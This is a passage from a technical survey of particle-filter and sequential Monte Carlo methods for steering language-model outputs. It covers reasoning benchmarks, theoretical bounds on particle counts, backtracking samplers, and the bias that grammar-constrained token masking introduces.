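Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, developed this idea for mathematics problems. (The conference version has the title *Rollout Roulette*.) A particle is a partial solution, and each move adds one reasoning step. Suppose a judge accepts step t with probability rt, the step's score between 0 and 1. The sampler should return solutions in which the judge accepts every step, so the target is

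σ(solution) ∝ p0(solution) · r1 · r2 · … · rT

The algorithm starts with N first steps from the language model and then repeats three operations until every solution is finished:

1. Score each partial solution with the reward model.
2. Draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to exp(score).
3. Have the language model add a step to each unfinished particle.

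The language model serves as the proposal, so its probabilities cancel and the weights depend only on the scores. However, drawing in proportion to exp(score) does not lead to the target above, because over T rounds it weights a solution by exp(r1 + … + rT) instead of by the product of its scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a flawless partial solution is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn in a given round as a worthless one. Under the product, a single score of zero would rule a solution out.

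### Combining the step scores

If the reward model scores each step separately, the sampler needs one number for the whole partial solution. Puri and colleagues compared the product of the step scores, the lowest score and the last score. They also tried "model aggregation", in which the reward model takes the partial solution as one block and returns a single score.

The combined score of the finished solution becomes the potential only if each round's weight is the new combined score divided by the previous one, as with a twist function. If the sampler instead uses exp(combined score) as the weight in every round, it counts early scores repeatedly. For example, two three-step solutions could be equally likely under the base model, but one starts well and goes wrong, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, while the other improves, with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.

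| Combined score | Final value, worsening solution | Final value, improving solution | Improving : worsening, weights as ratios | Improving : worsening, exp(score) every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.144 | 0.216 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Last | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

With ratios of the last score, the sampler returns the improving solution 4.5 times as often as the one that went wrong. With exp(last score), it returns both equally often. With the product or the lowest score, it more often returns the solution that went wrong.

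The right way to combine step scores depends on what each score means. If it is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If it is the probability that the partial solution will end in the right answer, the last score already accounts for the earlier steps. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, found this pattern when they used combined scores to weight votes among finished solutions. With scores that estimated eventual success, the last score did best, and the product did badly in every setting because each extra step multiplies the total by a number below one, which favours short solutions. With a reward model trained on human step labels, the lowest score did best and the product came close. In a test on 100 problems,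 Puri and colleagues' filter gained most from larger budgets when it used model aggregation.

### Random resampling and beam search

Beam search uses the same scores but always keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions. Suppose four partial solutions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. A beam search that keeps two discards the last two. The particle filter draws four times, with probabilities of about 31%, 28%, 25% and 17%. The solution that scored 0.7 has a 68% chance of surviving, and the lowest-scoring one survives about half the time. Puri and colleagues argue that this makes sampling more robust to an imperfect reward model, because errors in the scores affect which solution scores highest more than they affect a typical sample.

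They tested the filter on two Llama and two Qwen2.5-Math models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B supplied the rewards, and every method could generate 64 solutions. The strongest baseline was DVTS, which runs beam searches on several separate subtrees. On MATH500, the filter solved 59.6% of problems with Llama-3.2-1B, versus 52.8% for DVTS, and 74.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, versus 65.7%. Its lead was only 2.0 and 1.6 points with the two Qwen models, which were already better at mathematics. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the filter solved one or two more than DVTS with each model.

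The claim that the filter "scales" 4 to 16 times faster comes from comparing budgets. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, DVTS needed 128 solutions to match the filter's accuracy with 8. The best Qwen result, 87.0%, equalled the score of OpenAI's o1-preview. That milestone is now history, but the comparisons between methods on the same model remain informative. (The next section compares particle filtering with best-of-N problem by problem.)

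Puri and colleagues also tried running the filter several times, carrying one solution from each run into the next. At equal budgets, this had no marked benefit. Splitting the budget among independent filters of 16 particles worked better than using one large filter, perhaps because separate populations cannot all collapse onto the same beginning.

### Learning the value of a partial solution from final answers

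Human step labels are expensive, and a reward model trained on one language model's continuations may be inaccurate for another. Feng and colleagues therefore train a value function V for the model that will generate the solutions. V is the probability that this model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given partial solution. It is also the optimal twist when the potential is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for all others. To train V without step labels or tree search, they generate complete solutions, check the final answers and apply contrastive twist learning with the correct solutions as positive samples.

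When the filter runs, it uses the square root of V instead of V itself. A reasoning step has too many possible wordings for the sampler to draw it from the ideal proposal, so the base model writes it unaided. Suppose resampling gives each beginning a share π of the particles before the last step. The average squared weight after that step is then

sum over beginnings of p0(beginning)² · V(beginning) / π(beginning)

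If the shares must sum to one, this is smallest when π is proportional to p0 · √V. The same argument, applied backwards, gives √V at every earlier step, but each choice is optimal only for the step that follows it.

In the two-token example, V is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. If the sampler resamples on V, 8% of the particles begin with A. Almost all of these continue with x and fail, and the few that succeed each have 100 times the weight of a text that begins with B. If it resamples on √V instead, 47% of the particles begin with A, and those that succeed have only 10 times the weight. The number of samples required by the variance rule, ρ, falls from 9.2 to 3.0. For whole texts drawn from the base model, ρ is also 9.2, so resampling on V is no improvement by this measure.

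Feng and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llemma and DeepSeek. For each problem they generated 240 solutions in batches of 40, resampled at most five times, and chose the answer by a vote of the finished solutions, weighted by the value function. With DeepSeek on MATH500, this solved 60.8% of problems. A plain majority vote among independent solutions solved 52.8%, and the best vote weighted by a conventional reward model solved 55.2%. An unweighted vote among the filtered solutions solved 55.6%, so filtering alone added about three percentage points and weighting the votes added about five more. With Llemma, the weighted vote reached 46.4%, compared with 43.6% for the best conventional method.

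Other twists did worse with Llemma. Using V without the square root lowered accuracy, as did a value function learned from another model's continuations. A reward model that judged whether each step was correct did not help guide generation at all. Like the sampler that only avoids dead ends, it does not account for how likely the language model is to reach a right answer.

### When early scores are too confident

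Random resampling can still fill the population with copies of one solution. Suppose one in sixteen partial solutions scores 0.99 in every round and the others score 0.5. Weighting by exp(score) multiplies the ratio of high-scoring to other solutions by about 1.6 per round, so in a large population the high-scoring share grows from 6% to 90% in ten rounds. If these solutions scored well only because their openings sounded confident, most of the remaining computation is wasted.

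In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues looked for such errors on 128 MATH500 problems. They compared the reward model's scores for the first 1,000 tokens of a solution with the probability that the full solution would be correct, and found that the scores were generally too high. If a reward model overrated every particle by the same factor, weights proportional to the scores would not change, so the harm comes from unequal errors. The researchers also found that the weights were very uneven early in a run, and that runs with a larger effective sample size solved more problems.

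Their remedy, Entropic Particle Filtering, makes early resampling less selective. During the first half of the allowed steps, it checks whether the effective sample size (ESS) is at most half the number of particles. If so, it calculates a temperature,

(N / ESS) · (1 − t/T)

where t is the current step and T is the maximum. It then divides every score by the temperature before taking exponentials and resampling. With sixteen particles, an ESS of 4 and a quarter of the steps completed, the temperature is 3. A particle with 27 times the weight of another then has only 3 times its weight. Under these conditions the temperature is never below 1, so the rule never makes resampling more selective.

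The rule needs scores with a wider range than probabilities. With scores between 0 and 1, the ESS stays above 78% of N, so the rule would never take effect. It can take effect with log odds, for instance, because a probability of 0.99 then outweighs one of 0.5 by a factor of 99.

A second variant also looks one step ahead. Before resampling, the language model writes a trial next step for each particle, and the reward model scores that step. The sampler multiplies the particle's weight by this score, resamples and discards the trial steps. The language model then writes new next steps for the surviving particles. Looking ahead penalizes a solution that looks good so far but is about to go wrong, although a single trial step gives a noisy estimate.

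The next table gives percentage accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Each figure is an average over five runs and over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles. The Qwen3 models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but Giannone and colleagues switched this off.

| Model and test | Best-of-N | Particle filter | Entropic filter | Entropic filter with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
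| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

The entropic filter beats the ordinary one in six of the eight rows, and look-ahead improves it further in all four rows that include it. When Giannone and colleagues weight their averages towards large budgets, the entropic filter leads in all eight cases, but it leads in only four when they weight them towards small budgets. These averages suggest the opposite of their claim that the advantage is greatest with few particles.

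They also compared the filter with models trained to reason at length. On the 2025 AIME, with up to 12,000 tokens per solution, the entropic filter raised Qwen3-1.7B from 16.6% to 38.9%. With its long reasoning switched on and a limit of 32,000 tokens, the same model scored 35.5%, or 41.1% with best-of-N. The comparison does not hold compute equal, since three particles can together use more than 32,000 tokens. It also omits a filter applied to the long reasoning itself, so it cannot show whether the two gains add up.

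Flattening the weights can limit the damage from overconfidence, but it cannot correct a reward model that consistently scores wrong solutions above correct ones. Some later work changes the reward model instead. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that training labels often come from only a few continuations. If all four continuations succeed, the true success rate could still be 60%, since four successes in a row happen 13% of the time at that rate. Its reward model therefore also estimates how reliable each score is, and the sampler uses both numbers to decide which uncertain partial solution to continue and when to stop. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also accounts for uncertainty about the model that writes the solutions. It lowers its reward estimates and reports more accurate scores on reasoning tasks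 with images and text.

### Agents behind an interface

Many of the strongest models are available only through interfaces that do not provide full token probabilities. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies particle filtering to agents built on such models. The model itself proposes every action, so computing the weights does not require its probabilities. Each particle is a trajectory made up of the agent's actions so far and the environment's responses. Resampling must also copy the environment's state, which is possible in a simulated shop but not after an agent has sent a real email.

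The target is the familiar p0 · exp(reward/β), where the reward is the total over the trajectory. After each move from state s to state s′, the weight changes by the factor

exp[V(s′) − V(s) + r(s)/β]

Here V(s) is the logarithm of the average of exp(total reward/β), where the total counts rewards from state s onwards, including r(s). The term r(s)/β adds back the reward at s, which V(s′) leaves out.

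To estimate V, Hwang and colleagues run the agent on training tasks and train an open model of 3 to 11 billion parameters to predict the reward still to come. The model predicts the expected reward, which can undervalue risky trajectories, but they report that it works well compared with an estimate of V that takes more compute. *NeSyFS* (2026), another particle filter for agents, requires no training. A language model judges whether the last action made progress, and the weight is exp(λ) if so and 1 otherwise.

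Hwang and colleagues tested their method on online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and Minecraft-style crafting (TextCraft). Each score below is the reward of the best of fifteen trajectories, except in the single-trajectory column. "Prompted value" means they asked an untrained model to estimate the value.

| Environment and agent model | One trajectory | Best-of-15 | Filter, prompted value | Filter, learned value |
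|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.640 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.506 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
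| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.790 |

The learned value beats best-of-15 in eight of nine rows. The exception is GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, where the agent was already strong. Hwang and colleagues suspect that its trajectories were too short and similar for the value model to learn enough from them, so the filter discarded some good ones. They switched off the OpenAI models' built-in reasoning, so it is unclear how much the method would add with reasoning on. All the multi-trajectory scores assume that the user can see the true reward, or a good approximation, when choosing among the fifteen results.

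With the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the filter needed 25 trajectories per task to outperform training with GRPO, whose scores Hwang and colleagues took from an earlier paper. On SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini with the filter scored higher than GPT-5.1 with best-of-15 and cost less, averaging $0.06 per task compared with $0.18. Most of the lead in score came from the choice of model, because GPT-4.1-mini was already ahead when both models used best-of-15.

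### What the number of particles leaves out

Puri and colleagues note that generating 64 particles takes about as much computation as generating 64 independent solutions, if the server caches shared prefixes instead of recomputing them. But filtering can require much more computation from the reward model, because a filter may score each solution after every step, while best-of-N scores it once. If the reward model reprocesses all the preceding text each time, it processes 210 steps' worth of text for a solution of 20 equal steps, instead of 20.

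Storing intermediate results saves the reward model from reprocessing earlier steps, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model still performs about seven times as many operations per token as a 1-billion-parameter model that generates the solutions. The delay is smaller than this ratio suggests because the hardware can process many existing tokens at once, which is faster than generating them. Puri and colleagues still list the reward model's latency as a limitation. Hwang and colleagues reduce the delay by running their value model only at the start and at a few chosen resampling points.

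Memory also limits the number of particles. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of each unfinished text. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, these take up about 0.13 megabytes per token, so 32 separate solutions of 12,000 tokens need about 50 gigabytes. Copies can share the stored results for their common beginning, so a population that has collapsed needs less memory than one that contains many different lines of reasoning.

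Finally, the sampler cannot resample until the slowest particle has finished its step. Suppose a step usually takes 50 tokens but one in twenty takes 300. The average step is then 62.5 tokens, but with sixteen particles the longest step in a round averages about 190, roughly three times as long. Feng and colleagues limited the number of resamplings for this reason. They suggest resampling after a fixed number of tokens instead, which keeps the particles synchronized but can mean that the value model has to score a half-written step.

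## How accurate the estimate of future reward must be

A particle sampler with an unreliable twist function ψ still estimates Z correctly on average, but the text it returns may be far from the target. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* asks how many particles are enough when ψ is only an approximation. Its main theorem covers a sampler that extends N particles with the base model, weights them by ratios of ψ and resamples after each of H steps. A step can be one token or a longer block, and ψ must equal the true potential φ for finished texts. The total variation distance between the sampler's output and the target is then at most

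√( H² · C · (χ² + 1) / N )

### Coverage and the error of the estimate

C is the action-level coverage, the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next step over the base model. In the two-token example, C is 100 because the target always continues A with y, which has a base probability of 0.01. A better proposal reduces C. If the sampler draws second tokens only from those the constraint permits, the largest remaining factor is 9.2, for B at the first step.

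The other quantity, the chi-squared divergence χ², measures the error of ψ. A perfect estimate ψ* would give each beginning a probability proportional to p0 · ψ*, while the sampler is designed to draw it with probability proportional to p0 · ψ. χ² is the average ratio of the first probability to the second, over beginnings drawn from the target, minus one. (This average ratio is the ρ in the variance rule for importance sampling.) χ² is zero if ψ is perfect, and the theorem uses its largest value over all lengths. In the two-token example, an estimate that is right about B but rates A either ten times too high or ten times too low has a divergence of 0.61.

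Because the divergence is an average, ψ need not be accurate for every text. But the divergence is sensitive to good beginnings that ψ rates far too low, and it is infinite if ψ gives zero to a beginning that the target can produce. A second version of the theorem handles such cases by replacing χ² + 1 with a chosen limit M and adding, for each length, the target probability of beginnings whose share under ψ is too small by a factor of M or more. If ψ wrongly excludes beginnings with 1% of the target's probability at one length, the bound rises by 0.01, and using more particles cannot remove that part of the error.

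### Why the bound holds

The proof uses Ẑ, the product of a run's mean weights, as an estimate of Z. Multiplying Ẑ by the probability that the run returns a particular text, then averaging over runs, gives exactly Z · σ(text), where σ is the target distribution. If Ẑ equaled Z in every run, the output would therefore follow σ exactly. When Ẑ varies, the total variation distance between the output distribution and σ is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z| divided by 2Z.

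It remains to bound the gap between Ẑ and Z. After each step, the estimate so far times the particles' weighted average of ψ*/ψ gives a running forecast of the final estimate. This forecast starts at Z, and it ends at Ẑ because ψ and ψ* agree on finished texts. It is a martingale, meaning that no step changes it on average, so all its movement is noise from the N random draws. The noise in one step has an average size of at most Z · √(C(χ² + 1)/N), and adding this bound over H steps gives the theorem.

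Random errors in different steps partly cancel, which would usually allow a smaller total. However, that argument depends on the variance of the running estimate, which can grow exponentially with H even when χ² never exceeds 2.

### A sufficient number of particles

Suppose a text has 100 steps, C = 2 and χ² = 1, and we want a distance of at most 0.1. The theorem gives

N = 100² × 2 × 2 / 0.1² = 4,000,000

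Because this is an upper bound, four million particles are enough, but far fewer may do. The proof includes a factor of one half that the theorem's statement omits, and keeping it reduces the number to one million. For the ten-particle sampler with perfect foresight, the bound is 2 × √(9.2/10), or about 1.9, while the true distance is 0.31 and no total variation distance can exceed 1.

The formula is more useful for showing how N grows. Doubling the number of steps or halving the permitted distance quadruples N. With the same coverage, rejection sampling from the base model could need as many as 2^100 draws, because the target can double the probability of the right token at every step.

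### When small inconsistencies multiply

Nobody can compute χ² without knowing ψ*, but one can test ψ against itself. As the section on learned twist functions explained, a perfect ψ for a partial text equals the average of its values one step later, weighted by the base model. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* defines the Bellman error ε by the largest violation of this rule: the two sides never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. It also assumes that ψ never changes by more than a factor of L in one step. A sufficient number of particles is then

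N = L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H − 1)) / (2 × distance)

For H = 100 steps, L = 2 and a distance of 0.1, this comes to 32,000 particles if ε = 0, about 12 million if ε = 0.01 and about 10^17 if ε = 0.05. The exponential factor stays bounded if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/H. With ε = 1/H it is below e⁶, about 403, so the number of particles grows in proportion to H and the total work in proportion to H².

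The paper also proves lower bounds for any algorithm that learns about the problem only by sampling steps from the base model and evaluating ψ. In the worst case, getting within a distance of 1/3 of the target takes time that grows at least as fast as L^(2H/3). If the Bellman error is at most ε, this bound becomes (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For H = 100 steps, L^(2H/3) is about 10^20 when L = 2, while (1 + ε)^(2H/3) is about 1.9 when ε = 0.01.

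The paper concludes from these results that avoiding exponential cost requires a Bellman error of order 1/H. That is right if we know only the Bellman error of ψ, because errors in the same direction multiply. An error of 10% per step can make ψ wrong by a factor of nearly 14,000 after 100 steps. But the errors need not build up. If ψ is always within 10% of ψ*, its Bellman error can be as high as 21% at every step, yet χ² is at most 0.21 and the first theorem still gives a number of particles that grows only as H². A large Bellman error therefore suggests that ψ may be too inaccurate to use, but does not prove it.

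### Errors that only a later step reveals

If the Bellman error is very small, a single particle is enough, provided that each token is sampled in proportion to p0 · ψ. The total variation distance from the target distribution is then at most 2Hε. With larger errors, this token-by-token sampler can fail even when ψ is always close to the true value.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a base model that writes *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability and a constraint that forbids *c*. Under the target, each letter is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. If ψ is correct except that it is 10% too high for texts that end in *a*, the sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. The distance between its output distribution and the target is then about 0.19 for texts of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

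ψ does contain the information needed to correct this bias, but it arrives one step late. After an a, the current value is 10% too high, while the average of the next values is only 5% too high. VGB, the sampler that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, makes use of this difference by sometimes deleting its last token. From any partial text, it chooses among these moves:

- delete the last token, with weight ψ(text);
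- append token v, with weight p0(v | text) · ψ(text + v).

The sampler rescales the weights to sum to one and picks a move at random. For technical reasons, the version in the proofs also makes no move half the time. In the example, the sampler deletes the last letter 51.2% of the time if it is an *a* and 48.8% if it is a *b*, which offsets its bias toward writing *a*.

This works in general because, in the long run, the walk crosses each link equally often in both directions. A link joins a text to the same text with one more token, and the walk crosses it at a rate proportional to p0 · ψ for the longer text. A complete text has only one link, back to the text without its last token. If ψ equals φ for complete texts, the walk therefore visits them in proportion to p0 · φ, which is the target. Errors in ψ for partial texts affect only how long the walk takes to reach these proportions.

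In the two-token example with ψ(A) ten times too high, VGB deletes A on 91% of its visits to A and deletes B on only half of its visits to B. In the long run, Ay makes up the correct 8.3% of the complete texts VGB visits, compared with 47% for the token-by-token sampler. But if the walk stopped at the first complete text it reached, it would return Ay 14% of the time.

### Particles compared with backtracking

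Rohatgi and colleagues assume that ψ is within a constant factor of ψ* for every partial text and exact for complete ones. The number of moves the walk needs to come close to the target then grows roughly as H². The walk may end at a partial text, and rerunning it until it ends at a complete one raises the total to about H³. Making the walk stay longer at complete texts brings this back to H².

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* shows that particles can do about as well under the same assumption if the sampler sometimes discards a whole run and starts again. The sampler keeps a run's text with a probability proportional to Ẑ, up to a cap. This works because, as the proof above shows, runs weighted by Ẑ return texts in exactly the target's proportions. With this rejection step, the error falls exponentially as the number of particles grows.

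The table compares growth rates for a permitted distance d. It leaves out constants, some logarithmic factors and the dependence on C and L.

| Sampler | Assumption about ψ | Total work | Successive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SMC | χ² bounded at every length | H³/d² | H |
| Standard SMC | Bellman error of order 1/H | H²/d | H |
| SMC with restarts | Within a constant factor of ψ* everywhere | H² · log(H/d) | H per attempt |
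| VGB | Within a constant factor of ψ* everywhere | H² · log(1/d) | H² · log(1/d) |

The last column shows the practical difference. A particle sampler can extend all its particles at once, so with enough hardware it finishes a run in H rounds, while VGB must make its moves one at a time.

The guarantees differ more if ψ is accurate only on average. The particle theorem still guarantees a small total variation distance. For VGB, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that most texts in the target are not too rare in the output, and the number of moves grows as H⁵. With 100 steps and average errors of up to a factor of two, 90% of the target's texts could each be up to 192,000 times too rare.

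The two methods are nevertheless closely related. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* proves that, if their random choices are matched, VGB visits the same collection of texts as a particle sampler in which each particle has a random number of descendants that doesn't depend on the other particles. Each particle corresponds to the part of VGB's walk between adding a token and deleting it.

### Limits of particle methods

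Even with a perfect ψ, the number of particles needed can grow with the length of the text if the particles draw their tokens from the base model. Suppose the base model writes fair coin flips, and each 1 doubles a text's potential. Under the target, two thirds of the flips are 1s. With ten particles, only 65.1% are 1s, because each particle's share of the weight depends on the others, and when many draw a 1 at the same time, each gains less. This small shortfall occurs at every flip, so the distance from the target grows from about 0.13 for 100 flips to 0.9 for 10,000. In this example, the number of particles has to grow at least in proportion to √H.

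A rejection step fixes this. The sampler picks a particle at random, extends it with the base model and keeps the result with probability ψ(new text) / (η · ψ(old text)), where η is large enough that this probability never exceeds one. It repeats this until it has N new particles. In the coin example, it can keep every 1 and half of the 0s, which gives exactly two thirds 1s regardless of the other particles. The distance is then at most the sum over all steps of √(χ²/N), which is zero for a perfect ψ even with one particle. The rejection step requires up to η times as many draws on average.

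When ψ is imperfect, some dependence on length is unavoidable for any method that chooses its partial texts at each length without using the values of ψ for longer ones. For long enough texts, such a method needs more than

log H / (4 log log H)

particles to avoid missing most of the target, even if C = 2 and ψ is always within a factor of e³ (about 20) of the truth. The proof uses estimates that reveal whether a token was good only after a delay. A sampler with one particle has to guess. One with several can keep both options, but while it waits, new choices arise that also call for extra particles. Backtracking escapes this limit because it can use later values to undo earlier choices.

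This bound is mainly of theoretical interest, since it is below two particles even for a text of a million steps. It is also far below the number that the main theorem guarantees is enough, which grows as H². As of March 2026, the researchers listed closing such gaps as an open problem.

### Tests with known targets

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with the token-by-token sampler on small tasks. On the three-letter problem with a trained ψ, VGB came closer to the target, and its advantage increased with length. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's mix of lengths was closer to the target's, but the two samplers did about equally well on the types of object and the number of distinct test cases. VGB usually needed more computation. To save time, the researchers also stopped at the first complete text, which they acknowledge can bias the output.

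The particle theorem is hard to test on real language models because nobody knows the target well enough to measure C, χ² or the sampler's error. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* avoids this problem by using two prompts with the same model. The base distribution is the model's output for one prompt, such as a request for a scene about a dragon negotiating peace, and the target is its output for another, such as a request for the same scene told as a news article. The potential is the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two prompts, and ψ* is the same ratio for a partial text. The researchers can therefore sample from the target directly and choose how wrong to make ψ.

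The experiments used 32 particles with Qwen3-0.6B. In the first, ψ was perfect and the target prompt varied. The sampling error rose with the target's divergence from the base model, which served as a stand-in for C. In the second, the base and target prompts were the same, so coverage was perfect, but ψ favoured a different style early in the text. Across 50 such styles, the error correlated at 0.81 with the KL divergence between the correct and estimated distributions of half-finished texts. The experiments used KL divergences because χ² was too noisy to estimate.

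These results support the theorem's choice of predictors, but not its numerical bound. The values of χ² appeared to be far larger than the number of particles, in which case the bound gives no useful guarantee, yet the sampler still benefited from ψ. The measure of error was also weak, because it compared only the average log probabilities that the model assigned to the sampler's texts and to the target's, and these averages can be equal even when the two distributions are quite different.

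### More error and more correct answers

The theory did less well on mathematics problems. The researchers used a small Qwen2.5 model to write solutions and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as ψ. They ran each method 100 times on every problem in MATH500, with 32 particles for the filter and 32 independent solutions for best-of-N. Both methods returned the solution with the highest reward score. The particle filter was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME were similar. These results make it unlikely that the higher averages Puri and colleagues reported came from large gains on a few problems and losses on many others.

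The team then changed how sharply the reward model separated good partial solutions from bad ones and estimated χ² at each setting. According to the theorem, a larger χ² should mean worse sampling. But on ten MATH500 problems, a larger χ² often came with higher accuracy of a randomly chosen particle.

The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some right ones. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the definition of χ². Suppose one estimate leaves 90% of the particles on wrong partial solutions and distributes the rest correctly. Its χ² is 9. A second estimate removes every wrong partial solution but also cuts one valid method's share from 1% to one in a million. Its χ² is about 100, although it would solve far more problems than the first.

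Other explanations are possible. The estimates of χ² may be unreliable here too, and ten problems is a small sample. The reward model may also rank partial solutions well even if its scores are not good estimates of the probability of success. Sharpening the scores could then improve the selection while moving ψ further from ψ*. We cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right. For users who need only one correct answer, the researchers suggest the weaker goal of covering some part of the target instead of being close to all of it.

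## How token masking distorts the distribution, and how it is corrected

A parser, which checks a text against a grammar, can give a crude estimate of future reward, which is 1 if a partial text still has a valid completion and 0 if not. Token masking, a common way to make a language model write valid JSON, database queries or program code, uses only this estimate, so it has the same flaw as the sampler in the two-token example that only avoids dead ends.

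### How a parser finds the allowed tokens

A grammar is a set of rules for building texts from smaller parts. For example, an expression might consist of an opening bracket, an operator, two shorter expressions and a closing bracket. To apply these rules, software compiles them into an automaton that reads the text from left to right and keeps a stack of unfinished parts. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) defines a next token as allowed if the automaton, after reading it, can still reach the end of some valid text. The end marker is allowed only if the text is complete. The decoder then sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum.

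A model's tokens often don't line up with the words of the grammar. For example, a model might write the operator "bvand" in several pieces, and the parser advances only when the whole word is finished. A separate lexer tracks the characters of the unfinished word. After "bv", for instance, only "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor" might still be possible.

Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars describing the same set of texts always allow the same next tokens, although one may take far longer to process. Replacing a grammar with an equivalent one can therefore make masking faster, but it can't remove the distortion.

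### Seventeen binary strings

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distortion with a model that writes five random bits, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The grammar permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Conditioning the model on the grammar gives each of these 17 strings probability 1/17.

Both bits are allowed at the first step, so masking changes nothing there and the model draws 0 half the time. After a 0, only further 0s are allowed, and masking raises the probability of each from 1/2 to 1. Masked sampling therefore produces 00000 with probability 1/2 instead of 1/17, and each of the other 16 allowed strings with probability 1/32.

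The error comes from rescaling at each step. The base model would follow the first 0 with four more only once in sixteen attempts, which is a reason to start with 0 less often. But rescaling doubles the string's probability at each of those four steps, which cancels the factor of sixteen. In general, masking divides a text's base probability by the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step. This product differs from text to text, whereas conditioning divides the base probability of every valid text by the same number, Z.

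*AdapTrack* gives an example with real code. A programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library wants the rank of a matrix. The model gives 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank` and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Masking allows the first token, "matrix", because some valid names begin with it, but then blocks "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. As a result, `matrix_power` becomes the most likely output, at 57.70%.

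### The exact rule

For a 0/1 constraint, the optimal twist of a partial text is the probability that the base model finishes it validly, written h(text) here. The exact next-token rule is then

σ(v | text) = p0(v | text) · h(text + v) / h(text)

The rule multiplies each token's base probability by h after the token divided by h before it, where h is the chance of finishing validly. Probability theorists call this a Doob h-transform. In the binary example, h is 17/32 at the start, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the first bit should be 0 with probability 1/2 × (1/16)/(17/32) = 1/17.

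Masking is correct at any step where all the allowed tokens have the same h. If their values of h differ by at most a factor of c, each masked probability is within a factor of c of the correct one. Alpay and Senturk use this spread in h to bound the distortion. In their example, the model has a 10% chance of finishing validly after *a* and a 1% chance after *b*. Masking draws *b* 40% of the time, but the correct figure is about 6%.

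### Learning from dead ends

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, an algorithm for sampling from the correctly conditioned model, a task they named grammar-aligned decoding. ASAp starts by assuming that h is 1 for every partial text it has not visited. Each sample reveals forbidden tokens along its path, and ASAp uses them to recompute h from the end of the path back to the start. In the binary example, one draw of 00000 lowers the estimate of h for an initial 0 from 1 to 1/16, so every later sample starts with 0 at the correct rate.

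The estimates never fall below the true values and approach them as the algorithm collects samples for the same prompt, but the first sample has all the bias of masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter version that removes each forbidden text it draws from the distribution and then starts again from the beginning. The texts it returns follow the target distribution exactly, because the method is rejection sampling that never draws the same forbidden text twice.

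ASAp works well if a few mistakes account for most of the forbidden probability. But if each token has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, only about one 100-token text in 170 is valid, and there are far too many mistakes to learn one at a time. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write without a given vowel. Their version of ASAp needed an average of 321 model calls per token of output and often reached the limit of 2,000 calls after a few words. On a full SQL grammar, Özgü and colleagues waited about 84 minutes for a single ASAp sample.

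### Going back part of the way

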